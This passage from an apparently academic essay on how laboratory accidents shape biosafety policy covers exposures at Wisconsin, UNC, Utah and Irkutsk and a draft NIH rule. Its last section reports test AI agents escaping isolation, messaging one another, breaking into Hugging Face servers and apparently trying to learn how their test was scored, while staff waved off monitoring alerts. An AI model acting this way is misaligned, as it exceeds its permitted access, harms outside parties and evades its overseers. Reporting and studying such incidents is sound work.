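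Nobody had a larger policy proposal that relied on the Dugway case either. The obvious lesson, that laboratories should prove their spores are dead, was important but technical, and few people opposed it. In January 2017 the select agent regulations did gain stricter requirements for inactivating pathogens, which also applied to civilian laboratories. These may be the most lasting result of the affair, though CDC's mistakes in 2014 had already shown the same need.

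Weariness may also have played a part, since Birkland suspects that frequent events lose their force and Dugway was the fourth federal accident to make news in a year. The hearing and press coverage count against that explanation, although they led to less action than the earlier accidents did.

### Clustering, famous names and a ready proposal

The pathogens' names helped draw attention to the accidents. Most people know what anthrax and smallpox are, and many members of Congress and their staff remembered the anthrax letters of 2001. Reporters did not have to explain why the accidents mattered, as they would have with *Brucella*. But a frightening name is not enough if few people hear about the accident. The same CDC laboratory had sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006, and the only response CDC describes is a set of new internal checks.

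Prompt disclosure helps to explain the difference from 2006, and from the hundreds of releases that the public knows only as an annual total. In 2014 people heard about the anthrax incident while CDC staff were still taking antibiotics and nobody yet knew that all of them would stay well. That uncertainty gave the story some of the suspense of an accident with casualties. Dugway's disclosure was about as prompt, however, so promptness cannot explain why the responses in 2014 and 2015 differed. The bird flu case came out more slowly, and the delay became part of the scandal.

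CDC's reputation mattered in a similar way. A mistake by an obscure laboratory reflects on that laboratory, but CDC sets standards for others and helps enforce the select agent rules. If CDC could mishandle anthrax and bird flu, people could reasonably doubt other laboratories too, as the Cambridge Working Group pointed out. Critics could not have made this argument as easily about an unnamed institution in a report to Congress.

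The clustering probably did more than any of these to turn separate mistakes into a national issue. If the anthrax accident had been the only one, Becker's reading of it as human error might have held. But by July 11, two other accidents and a list of older ones had also become public. CDC shipped both live anthrax and live botulism bacteria in 2006 without any such effect, which suggests that the public has to hear of the accidents together. The number of failures alone is not enough either. Dugway's 575 shipments came from one source and were a single discovery, so the public heard about them as one story that kept getting larger.

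Fear, CDC's standing and the fact that the incidents came close together explain fairly well the hearing, the stopped shipments and the search of storage rooms. The pause in funding for gain-of-function research also required people who already wanted one, such as the Cambridge Working Group, and Dugway had no comparable group.

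## Exposures to engineered viruses in Wisconsin and North Carolina

When the Cambridge Working Group called for limits on engineered viruses in July 2014, it cited accidents with anthrax, smallpox and natural bird flu, but none with an engineered virus. Two such accidents had happened eight months earlier in Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. His team was one of the two that had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets. NIH knew about both accidents and had threatened to end Kawaoka's grant. The public learned of one in 2015 and the other in 2021.

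### A spill and a needlestick, 2013

*Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had "Unacceptable" Biosafety Protocols* (The Intercept, 2022) gives the fullest account, drawing on letters between the university and NIH. In November 2013 a researcher dropped a culture plate and splashed a little modified H5N1 on his protective suit, which left his ankles bare. He disinfected himself and went home with an antiviral drug and instructions to check his temperature. On a Saturday evening a week later, a researcher pricked his finger through his glove while drawing up liquid containing another modified strain. A colleague asked his family to pack for a hotel, and the laboratory manager then drove him home to quarantine for a week. The university alerted city and state health officials. Soon afterwards one of its biosafety officers told NIH about the accident and called the handling "an exceptional response".

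NIH disagreed with the university's plan to quarantine everyone at home. NIH guidelines allowed home quarantine after a low-risk exposure such as a needlestick, but anyone who might have inhaled the virus had to go to a dedicated facility, such as a hospital isolation room. Kawaoka had told NIH that he had access to a "designated quarantine apartment", which the university later put down to a misunderstanding between him and its administrators. Outside health experts had advised the university that a hospital quarantine would endanger medical staff and take up an isolation bed. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright replied that hospitals, unlike homes, have supervision and rooms built to limit transmission.

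NIH also objected to the bare ankles and to the use of a needle for a task that the laboratory's procedures did not allow. The university changed its rules, and NIH let the work resume on December 24.

The Intercept, Edward Hammond (who had revealed the Texas A&M infections) and the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz collected more than 5,500 pages of accident records covering 18 years. NIH did not threaten to withhold money in any other case that The Intercept examined. Rebecca Moritz, who then worked in the university's biosafety office, thought NIH had overreacted because of the dispute over gain-of-function research. An NIH official denied this. If Moritz is right, officials took a small accident seriously because they were already paying attention to the subject, whereas in the usual order an accident draws their attention to it.

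The university's later account is milder. In *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety*, Ackerman (2023), the university's vice chancellor for research, called the exchange with NIH "straightforward", which is hard to reconcile with a threat to end a grant. But Ackerman was right that the needlestick counted as low-risk under NIH's guidelines. Wisconsin's Republican members of Congress wrote in a letter published by WisPolitics that CDC had considered it a "serious exposure".

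The harm an infection could have done is uncertain. The university's biosafety director said the two strains were "not known to be mammalian transmissible". But Kawaoka said that the mutation at issue came from a patient sample and that his laboratory had not tested whether the virus could spread, so the director's statement offers limited assurance. Ebright argued that a strain partway towards spreading between mammals would still be a serious concern.

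### A loose air hose, 2019

Federal officials allowed Kawaoka's H5N1 experiments to resume in 2019. On December 9 of that year, a trainee's respirator hose came off while the trainee was watching two senior scientists take nasal samples from ferrets in a transmission experiment. According to UW–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019*, the hose was off for seconds, during a pause when the ferrets were in filtered cages and the virus was stored away. The trainee followed the quarantine procedure while university officials gathered the facts and consulted doctors, who gave medical clearance.

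The university told the Federal Select Agent Program immediately, and Kawaoka told the NIH institute that funded him within days. But the university decided that no exposure had occurred under NIH's criteria, so it did not report the incident to the NIH office that oversees such accidents. In late January, that office recommended that the university file a report. The university did so on February 10, 2020, 63 days after the incident, and in March the office replied that the response appeared appropriate.

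The incident became widely known on April 11, 2023, when *USA Today* published an excerpt from a forthcoming book by the journalist Alison Young. According to Ackerman, Young claimed that the university had tried to avoid giving regulators timely or adequate information. He replied the next day that the university had told them more than the rules required. Both claims had some support. One regulator knew of the incident at once, but another received a formal report only after two months, having suggested that the university submit one. The second regulator, however, found no fault with how the university had treated the trainee.

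Critics also objected that the university never told the public or local and state health officials about the incident, according to *Dangerous lab leaks happen far more often than the public is aware*, an article excerpted in the university's press clippings. If there was no exposure, those officials had nothing to act on, but without being told they could not judge for themselves whether there had been one.

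### Six incidents in North Carolina

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) reported 28 incidents with genetically engineered organisms to NIH between January 2015 and June 2020. Six of the incidents involved coronaviruses made in the laboratory. Young and Jessica Blake obtained the reports through a public records request and described them in ProPublica's *Near Misses at UNC Chapel Hill’s High-Security Lab Illustrate Risk of Accidents*. The article appeared on August 17, 2020, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC's COVID-19 research makes headway and headlines* (2020).

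ProPublica's *Here Are Six Accidents UNC Researchers Had With Lab-Created Coronaviruses* describes each incident. An infected mouse escaped briefly inside a laboratory, researchers twice dropped containers of virus, a cage of contaminated bedding fell to the floor, and mice bit two researchers. NIH said that four of the incidents involved a type of SARS-related coronavirus. The cage had held mice infected with a MERS virus, and the second bite, in April 2020, involved a strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. The reports record that the workers stayed well in four of the six cases. They give no outcome for a spill in 2017 or the bite in 2020, so those two count as casualty-free only because nobody recorded an illness.

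The two bites at UNC show how much discretion a university had over quarantine. In February 2016, a mouse infected with a SARS-related virus bit a scientist through two pairs of gloves. UNC discussed isolating her but let her go out in public for ten days if she wore a surgical mask and reported her temperature twice a day. In April 2020, another mouse bit a researcher, apparently without breaking the skin, and UNC ordered 14 days of quarantine at home and told the county's health department. The second bite looks less serious than the first, but it came during a pandemic, when it was widely known that people without symptoms could spread a coronavirus.

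UNC removed the names of the viruses from the records and would not disclose how it had modified them or what risk they posed to the public. The terms of its federal funding required it to release certain safety records on request. After ProPublica complained, NIH reminded UNC of its obligations, but UNC still withheld the details. UNC said it had notified the proper oversight agencies and taken corrective action as needed, and that its research had contributed to promising treatments for COVID-19.

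The missing names mattered because a near miss can meet Birkland's definition only by revealing a possible future harm. In 2015, UNC scientists and colleagues at the Wuhan Institute of Virology published a study of a hybrid SARS virus that could infect human cells. The mouse bit the scientist three months later, and UNC would not say whether the virus was such a hybrid. Experts who read the reports for ProPublica found the risks hard to judge without those details. Readers knew that something had gone wrong in a secure laboratory but could not tell whether it was a narrow escape or a minor injury.

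### What delay does to an event

The table takes the first public report of each incident from The Intercept, Ackerman and ProPublica. The Intercept gives only the year for Klotz's article on the spill.

| Incident | First public report | Disclosure lag | Monitoring of the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, spill, November 2013 | 2021 | 7 to 8 years | Temperature checks |
| Wisconsin, needlestick, November 2013 | 2015 | 18 months | 7 days at home |
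| Wisconsin, respirator, December 9, 2019 | April 11, 2023 | 3 years 4 months | Quarantine procedure, then medical clearance |
| UNC, escaped mouse, August 2015 | August 17, 2020 | 5 years | 10 days |
| UNC, spill, October 2015 | August 17, 2020 | 4 years 10 months | 10 days |
| UNC, cage bedding, November 2015 | August 17, 2020 | 4 years 9 months | 10 days |
| UNC, mouse bite, February 2016 | August 17, 2020 | 4 years 6 months | 10 days |
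| UNC, spill, April 2017 | August 17, 2020 | 3 years 4 months | Usual self-monitoring |
| UNC, mouse bite, April 21, 2020 | August 17, 2020 | 118 days | 14 days at home |

The median lag is four and a half years. Even in the fastest case, the public learned of the exposure more than three months after the quarantine should have ended.

An exposure is most alarming in the first days, when nobody knows whether the worker is infected. Suppose that the chance of infection is 5%, that every infection eventually causes symptoms, and that 90% of them do so within five days (all invented figures). If the worker is still well after five days, the chance that she is infected has fallen to

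(0.05 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

or from one in 20 to about one in 190. After two weeks it is close to zero. Somebody who reads about the accident years later can work out that it was once dangerous, but already knows how it ended. In Birkland's terms the event has lost its suddenness. The CDC anthrax accident of 2014, announced within days of its discovery, had kept it.

Delay also means that the public learns of an event after officials do, and in these incidents regulators had usually settled the matter by then. NIH had closed the 2013 dispute with a revised quarantine plan and the 2019 dispute with an e-mail. A reader who wanted action would have found that the obvious steps had already been taken. Texas A&M's infections also became public late, but regulators had not known about them either, which made the story a scandal. Wisconsin and UNC had reported to at least one federal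 agency each time, so critics had less to reveal.

Disclosure came late partly because there were no casualties. An infected worker would have needed treatment, and an outbreak of an engineered flu virus could hardly have stayed secret for four years. Late disclosure and harmless outcomes therefore tend to occur together, so their effects cannot be separated in these nine incidents.

Delayed disclosure can also keep an accident out of the debate to which it is most relevant. The accidents in Kawaoka's laboratory were direct evidence on whether gain-of-function researchers were more careful than the staff who had mishandled anthrax, but the public did not know about them in 2014. The needlestick became known in 2015, about seven months after the funding pause began.

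### The Wisconsin bill

Young's excerpt did have political consequences. Two weeks after it appeared, Wisconsin's Republicans in Congress wrote to federal health officials about the 2013 and 2019 incidents. In late August two Republican state legislators, Senator André Jacque and Representative Elijah Behnke, introduced a bill to ban gain-of-function research on "potentially pandemic pathogens" at the state's colleges and universities. An institution that broke the ban would lose its state funding for a year. Researchers would also have to notify the state health department 90 days before starting any work on such pathogens.

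According to Wisconsin Watch (2023), the bill defined these pathogens so broadly that the university believed it would cover common cold viruses. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who organised the Cambridge Working Group and favours tighter regulation, found the definition confusing. Its breadth also raised the bill's cost. The health department expected to need six more employees, at about $1.7 million a year, and the university system expected thousands of projects to come under review. Justin Kinney, a co-founder of the campaign group Biosafety Now, wanted a narrower definition. In testimony filed with that of Behnke (2024) in *Testimony on Senate Bill 401*, he estimated that at most one to three dozen laboratories in the state handled such pathogens.

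The sponsors used both exposures as evidence in their memo seeking co-sponsors. At the hearings in January 2024, Jacque said that someone had given investigators false information about the respirator, but he did not specify what was false. Behnke used the late disclosure as an argument. After mentioning the known close calls, he said, "I do wonder how many they have had that we don't know about."

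The bill had little to do with what went wrong in either incident. It contained no rules on respirators or quarantine and, as Wisconsin Watch describes it, no requirement to tell the public about accidents. With advance notice, the state would have known which virus the laboratory was using in 2019, but not that a hose had come loose. The ban would have prevented accidents by ending the experiments, which critics of gain-of-function research had wanted long before they knew of these two incidents.

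The argument over the origin of COVID-19 seems to have mattered more. The sponsors' press releases cited the pandemic's devastation, and several linked it to the Wuhan laboratory. US intelligence agencies had found no direct evidence that the virus came from a laboratory but could not rule it out. Jacque said the bill's definition came from a bill introduced in Texas earlier that year. Hess reported in *GOP-proposal limits pathogen research at higher education institutions* that both sponsors raised the Wuhan theory and the university's accidents at the Assembly hearing.

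The needlestick had been public since 2015, apparently without prompting any such bill. UNC had more incidents and a direct link to Wuhan, yet ProPublica's August 2020 article does not seem to have led to a hearing or a new rule. At the time, many people dismissed the idea of a laboratory origin as an attempt to shift blame. By 2023 the idea had much more political support, and accidents that had aroused little interest before became useful to legislators. The sponsors could point to Madison because of the exposures, but Kawaoka's experiments alone would have made his laboratory a target.

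The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 413* (2023) shows that the bill failed on April 15, 2024, while still in committee, after a hearing on January 10 and an amendment from Behnke two weeks later. Its Senate companion failed the same day. Democrats, including Governor Tony Evers, had shown no interest in the bill.

These hearings took place more than two years after the accident in December 2019, but within nine months of Young's excerpt. Researchers usually look for an event's effects within two years, so one who starts counting at the accident would conclude that it had no political effect.

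In February 2025, Jacque and seven other state legislators then asked President Trump to restrict gain-of-function research, and in May Trump signed an order that did so. His office's press release, *Sen. Jacque Applauds President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025), again listed the needlestick and the loose hose. Jacque told a reporter that he might revive his own bill, depending on the federal guidelines, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin GOP Lawmakers Praise Trump’s Order Limiting Funding For ‘Gain-of-Function’ Research* (2025). There is no sign that he had done so by 2026.

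## A classroom exposure in Utah, a death in Irkutsk and new NIH rules, 2026

The exposures in Wisconsin and North Carolina were all harmless and all disclosed late. Two cases that reached the news in 2026 differed from each other in both harm and speed of disclosure. In Utah, 32 people took preventive antibiotics after a college laboratory class. Nobody was infected, and the public learned of the exposure more than six months later. In the Siberian city of Irkutsk, an employee of a plague research institute died of pneumonia, and the news came out the same day. The death got far more attention, although nobody has shown that it was connected to the laboratory.

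Also in 2026, NIH proposed to replace safety rules that date from the 1970s, without a death or illness to prompt it.

### The wrong bacterium in a Utah classroom

In the Utah exercise, students had to identify an unnamed bacterium from its appearance and chemical reactions. Staff in the university's microbiology stockroom meant to supply *Plesiomonas shigelloides*, which can cause diarrhoea. On October 1, 2025, all the students identified the bacterium as *Neisseria meningitidis*, which caused three of the eight deaths that Blacksell and colleagues found in laboratories worldwide.

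The result looked credible because the stockroom freezer held a vial labelled *N. meningitidis*. The university threw the vial away without testing it, according to Jones, Keisling and colleagues in *Misidentification of a Specimen as Neisseria meningitidis* (CDC's weekly journal, July 2026). Stockroom employees had been handling the bacterium since September 22 in gloves and laboratory coats, but without respirators, eye protection or a safety cabinet.

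The state health department learned of the problem on October 2. The university counted 33 professors, students and employees who had handled the bacterium, and all but one took a preventive antibiotic. Two people, a student and someone who lived with an exposed employee, went to emergency departments with headaches. Doctors drew spinal fluid from both to test for meningitis, and neither person had the infection.

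On October 7 and 8, the state laboratory identified the bacterium as *Neisseria sicca*, which commonly lives in the nose and throat and is harmless to people with healthy immune systems. The students had done nothing wrong. This strain ferments sugars unusually, so the state laboratory also got results pointing to *N. meningitidis* when it repeated their tests. Only mass spectrometry and genome sequencing, which a teaching laboratory would not normally use, revealed the misidentification.

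The original error was that the stockroom handed out the wrong bacterium. Investigators found poor labelling, little supervision and inadequate records of who had handled which sample. Jones adds in *Neisseria Exposure in a Classroom Laboratory* that freezer boxes mixed organisms requiring biosafety level 1 with others requiring level 2.

Nobody was exposed to *N. meningitidis*, but the case counts as a near miss. If the label on the discarded vial was correct, the same disorganization could have exposed the class to the dangerous species. Even then, the accident would not have appeared in the federal total of releases, because *N. meningitidis* is not a select agent.

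The earliest public account seems to be a conference talk that Jones was due to give on April 22, 2026, seven months after the first supposed exposure. The press covered the story only after CDC published the full report in July. Ars Technica's *College lab class ends with 32 people on antibiotics* (2026) appeared on July 28 and called the events bizarre. Two days later, *A College Lab Mix-Up Left Over 30 People Thinking They Were Exposed* (Prada, 2026) described them in Vice as a "classic blunder-headed mix-up". The story reached China in early August through *高校实验课惊现“致命病菌”，32人接受抗生素治疗，结果……* (赵, 2026), which credited Ars Technica.

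By then the outcome had been known for nine months, so reporters could treat the incident as a curiosity that had ended well. Jones and colleagues also don't name the university, so readers didn't know which town to worry about. The university overhauled its stockroom's records, supervision and training, but there is no sign of a hearing or a new rule.

### What is known about the death in Irkutsk

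The Irkutsk case is much less clear. According to media reports cited in WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), an employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute of Siberia and the Far East entered hospital with severe pneumonia on September 29, 2026, and died on October 2. Russia confirmed the death. Local media named the employee, who was 28, as Daria Shipilova.

The hospital, in nearby Shelekhov, stopped admitting and discharging patients. The authorities put about 200 people under quarantine or observation, according to The Straits Times' *WHO unsure what caused pneumonia that killed plague-lab worker in Russia* (2026).

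The claim that she died of plague came from independent Russian outlets and a regional official. The outlets reported that a test tube of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, had broken at the institute. Hindustan Times' *Russian lab death sparks plague fears* gives the alleged date as about September 25 and says the accident is unconfirmed. Alexei Tsydenov, head of the neighbouring republic of Buryatia, was the first official to mention plague in public. He wrote on October 3 that a woman in the Irkutsk region had "died, maybe of the plague", as quoted in International Business Times' *Russian Lab Worker Dies of Suspected Plague in Siberia*. Russian media reported that he had added the "maybe" afterwards.

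Russia's public health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, rejected both claims. It called the illness pneumonia of unknown origin and said tests had found "no microorganisms associated with the patient's professional activities", according to The Korea Times' *Russia reports worker at Siberian plague institute got pneumonia from unknown cause* (2026). Two commissions inspected the institute and found that no accident had occurred and that it fully complied with safety requirements, VSE42.RU's *Смерть лаборантки напугала Сибирь* (2026) reported on October 8. Russia also told WHO that the woman and all her contacts had tested negative for the high-threat pathogens it had looked for, and that none of the contacts had developed symptoms.

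A laboratory infection is possible. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that a D. N. Shipilova from the institute co-authored research on *Yersinia pestis* published earlier that year. But the bacterium also occurs naturally around Irkutsk, so even a diagnosis of plague would not prove that she caught it at work.

Pneumonic plague spreads through droplets, so the absence of further cases is some evidence against it, though a single patient may not infect anyone. Gennady Onishchenko, a former head of Rospotrebnadzor, thought the illness was "most likely not the plague", according to IBC World News' *Russia probes suspected pneumonic plague death*.

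The negative tests are the best evidence against plague, but they all come from the Russian authorities. How much they prove depends on whether those authorities would have reported a positive result. Let *s* be the chance that the tests detect plague when it is present, and *h* the chance that officials would report a negative result whatever the tests found. If she had plague, the chance of a negative report is

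*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone put the chance of plague at 50% before the report, that *s* is 90%, and that the tests never give a false alarm. If officials are certain to be honest, the report lowers the chance of plague to 9%. If *h* is 20%, it lowers the chance only to 22%. Better tests would not help much, since raising *s* to 99% would still leave the chance at 17%. Outsiders therefore need test data they can check, or samples they can test themselves, more than they need further assurances.

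Later reports added grounds for suspicion but no diagnosis. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in *Разкрития за сериозни нарушения в руската лаборатория в Иркутск*, found that the institute had a record of safety violations. Inspectors had found that it lacked plans for disinfection after a dangerous leak, was short of specialised equipment and had not trained its senior managers properly. These failings make an accident more plausible but do not show that one happened. UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, nevertheless states that Shipilova became infected at the institute.

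### How Moscow, the WHO and Washington responded

The Russian government tried to play down the matter. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told the public and the media to follow Rospotrebnadzor's statements rather than "rumors or speculation". By October 6 the authorities had stopped monitoring contacts.

Other officials on the same side had already made the issue harder to contain, apparently without meaning to. The governor of Irkutsk, Igor Kobzev, called the illness a suspected case of "a particularly dangerous infection", The Korea Times reported. Tsydenov mentioned plague in a message meant to reassure residents of Buryatia that the woman had not been there. An aluminium plant in Shelekhov told its staff to wear masks.

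WHO learned of the death from the media on October 2 and asked Russia about it the next day. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on how states share information about outbreaks, give countries 24 hours to answer such a request. Russia answered days late, according to Dnes.bg's *Чумата в Сибир показа уязвимости в глобалната здравна сигурност*.

On October 6, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly asked for more information about what had caused the pneumonia and which pathogen had prompted the public health measures (Debroy, 2026, *Mystery Pneumonia At Russia’s Plague Lab Puts WHO On Alert*). The second question was a good one, because authorities don't usually isolate scores of people over an ordinary pneumonia. A suspicion of plague would explain the precautions, which would have been sensible even if the suspicion was wrong.

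WHO also asked Russia which tests it had run, what material the woman had worked with, and whether she had been vaccinated, according to Swissinfo's *WHO seeks details from Russia on deaths at plague control institute*. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Russian officials said she had received the appropriate vaccinations. Media outlets also reported that a second employee had pneumonia, or had died of it. WHO asked about these reports, and Russia replied that there were no further linked cases of severe pneumonia.

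In its October 10 notice, WHO found no evidence of continuing transmission but called the missing diagnosis "a key uncertainty". Its spokesman, Christian Lindmeier, thought the risk to the general public appeared low, according to NDTV's *No Plague Cases After Lab Worker Dies Of Severe Pneumonia*. UNN, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, later reported that WHO had asked Russia for details five times and received only the public statement again.

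On October 5 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he saw no cause for alarm but warned that the illness "could spread quickly". The State Department urged Russia to provide accurate information, and the CDC monitored the case. President Trump said the United States was watching "very strongly", offered help and planned to raise the matter with Vladimir Putin.

By the second half of October, discussion had moved from the death to the treaty. The European Parliament's health committee raised concerns about Russia's lack of transparency, according to Fakti.bg's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations*. The treaty requires countries to report events that could become an international emergency, but largely lets them judge which events qualify. The law professor Roojin Habibi told Dnes.bg that Russia could have decided a single case did not qualify. She thought it would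 still have been good practice to keep WHO informed, and arguably a mistake not to after COVID-19. The debate had not changed the treaty by the end of the month.

### One death and 33 possible exposures

| | Utah, 2025 | Irkutsk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 33 | About 200 |
| Illness | None from the bacterium | One fatal pneumonia |
| Connection with a laboratory | Certain | Unproven |
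| First public report | About 7 months after the first supposed exposure | On the day of the death |
| What remained unknown at that point | Almost nothing | The cause of death and whether anyone else was infected |
| Highest-ranking people to comment | State health officials | The US president and the head of WHO |
| What followed | New procedures in one stockroom | Quarantines, repeated WHO inquiries and a debate about a treaty, but no new rule by the end of October |

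The Utah case would seem more useful for warning about laboratory accidents, because investigators knew what had gone wrong and could say how to prevent it, while in Irkutsk there may have been no accident at all. Yet politicians and journalists on several continents discussed Irkutsk for weeks. In Latvia, for example, Jauns.lv published *Sibīrijas mēris un jaunu pandēmiju draudi*, an article on whether a deadly virus could escape from a laboratory there. The Utah report seems to have drawn mainly a few articles in science and general-interest outlets.

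The death accounts for much of this. Reporters could name a young victim, and the death met Birkland's criterion of harm regardless of its cause. It also gave the authorities a reason to quarantine a hospital, which nearby residents were almost certain to notice.

The two cases also differed in other ways. Nearly everyone has heard of plague, whereas few readers will know *N. meningitidis* by name. The Irkutsk institute belongs to a network that once supported Soviet biological weapons programmes, and relations between Russia and the West were already poor. A death from unexplained pneumonia at a hospital laboratory in Ohio would probably have attracted less notice abroad.

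Timing probably also mattered a good deal. If the Utah class had made the news on October 3, 2025, readers would have learned that more than thirty people might have a deadly infection, much like the first reports of CDC's anthrax accident in 2014. If Russia had quickly announced that a common bacterium caused the Irkutsk death and shared the evidence, interest would probably have faded within days, but secrecy left the cause an open question. Officials acted on a credible suspicion, as they had in Birmingham in 1978, but the Birmingham investigators could examine the laboratory themselves.

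In the first month, the Irkutsk death drew a great deal of attention but changed no rules. Attention from presidents does not reliably lead to regulation, but it is too early to judge what the death will change, because the usual two-year period for measuring an event's effects runs until October 2028.

### From the 2025 order to the NIH draft

By contrast, the draft NIH policy would bind thousands of researchers but did not follow a well-known accident. Its political background goes back to May 5, 2025, when Trump signed the executive order on gain-of-function research that Senator Jacque of Wisconsin had asked for. The order stopped federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in China and other countries of concern, and suspended such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready.

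On September 9, 2025, NIH announced an initiative to modernise its biosafety oversight. It then held six regional listening sessions and collected written comments. It published the resulting draft on August 19, 2026 (NIH, 2026).

The September initiative led to the NIH draft, as NIH itself describes, but it is less certain that the order led to the initiative. NIH's account of the draft's origins begins with the initiative and does not mention the order. The order also concerned a narrow class of experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, whereas the draft concerns everyday laboratory work. The order's more direct result seems to be the 2026 government policy that banned funding for those experiments. The order and the draft both came from an administration that wanted stricter control of biological research, which may be the main connection between them.

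NIH's current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend them to all biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves any of the following:

- natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, except plants
- toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease) and similar proteins
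- cells or organisms that contain any of these, again except plants

Most importantly, the draft would cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones. The present guidelines were written for genetic engineering, so they cover a needlestick with a modified flu virus but may not cover one with an unmodified virus, which could be just as dangerous. The draft would also reduce paperwork for low-risk research, including some that the present guidelines cover.

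NIH would enforce the policy through the terms of its grants. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the rules to all its research in this field, whoever pays for it. The rules would not bind private companies without NIH funding, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage their laboratories to comply voluntarily. The rules also might not have covered the Utah exercise, because the draft applies to research, and a class in which students identify a bacterium is not obviously research.

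Institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that review experiments, would still do much of the daily oversight. NIH wants to strengthen these committees, which the Sunshine Project called a failure more than twenty years ago.

NIH published a draft incident-reporting template alongside the policy and asked for comments. A common form would make accidents at different institutions easier to compare, but Wisconsin's delayed report on the loose respirator hose suggests that the choice of what to report matters more than the form's layout. The effect on public attention will also depend on whether NIH publishes the completed forms or journalists have to request them from one university at a time, as ProPublica did in North Carolina.

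NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it cannot apply to any laboratory before late April 2027. Until then, the current guidelines remain in force.

### What part the federal incidents played

Three sets of problems at federal institutions became known around the time of the order and the draft. The dates and contents of the policies suggest that each set influenced them less than it might seem.

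At the end of April 2025, NIH halted work at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which studies Ebola and other dangerous viruses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) blamed problems with contract staff that had damaged the facility's safety culture. Trump signed his order within a week. But Jacque and other legislators had asked for restrictions in February, and the order dealt with risky experiments and foreign funding, not contractors' conduct. The shutdown may have helped justify a decision that was already under way.

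The Fort Detrick shutdown is more likely to have influenced the September initiative. The facility was NIH's own, and better general oversight is supposed to catch failures of safety culture. However, NIH does not mention the shutdown in explaining the draft. It says that science has become more global and now crosses more disciplines than the old guidelines were written to cover. An agency has some reason to prefer that explanation to one involving its own laboratory, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

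The possible exposure to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana happened in November 2025, two months after the initiative began, so it cannot have started the process. It could have affected the text, since NIH worked on the draft for another nine months, but NIH does not mention the exposure in its explanation of the proposal. The policy would apply to the Montana laboratories because it covers NIH's own research as well as the work it funds elsewhere.

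The sale of federal laboratory equipment has the weakest connection to laboratory exposures and near misses. From 2022 to 2025, HHS and the Department of Agriculture sold 1,316 pieces of equipment they no longer needed, according to a GAO investigation described in CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Nine of them were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls. GAO was concerned that someone might use such machines to make a biological weapon. The departments had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment and had not assessed who might buy it.

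As well as counting the sales, GAO investigators used invented identities, including a fictitious non-profit organisation, to obtain four pieces of equipment that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The sting gave reporters a specific failure to describe, rather than only a sales record. GAO recommended that the agencies flag controlled equipment before disposal and assess the risks of selling it, and they generally agreed. The NIH draft regulates how scientists handle pathogens, but not how laboratories dispose of equipment such as freeze dryers.

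## AI agents that entered outside systems without permission, 2026

On July 21, 2026, about ten weeks before the death in Irkutsk, OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computer environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill in response, and in November California sued OpenAI.

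The models were running as AI agents, meaning that they used software tools to carry out tasks in many steps without a person approving each one. The term is unrelated to "select agents."

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 10 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they found ways to reach both.

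Hugging Face announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It had already told the police but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

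Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' behaviour. They found, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says that the attack did not improve their scores.

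The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also used four accounts on other companies' services and got deep into OpenAI's network. But Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

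The attack therefore caused no casualties, but it was only partly a near miss, because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in investigators. The serious harm was hypothetical, and Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. CDC's leaders were similarly uninformed in 2014, when their influenza team knew about a contaminated sample for weeks and did not tell them.

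### How well the attack fits Birkland's definition

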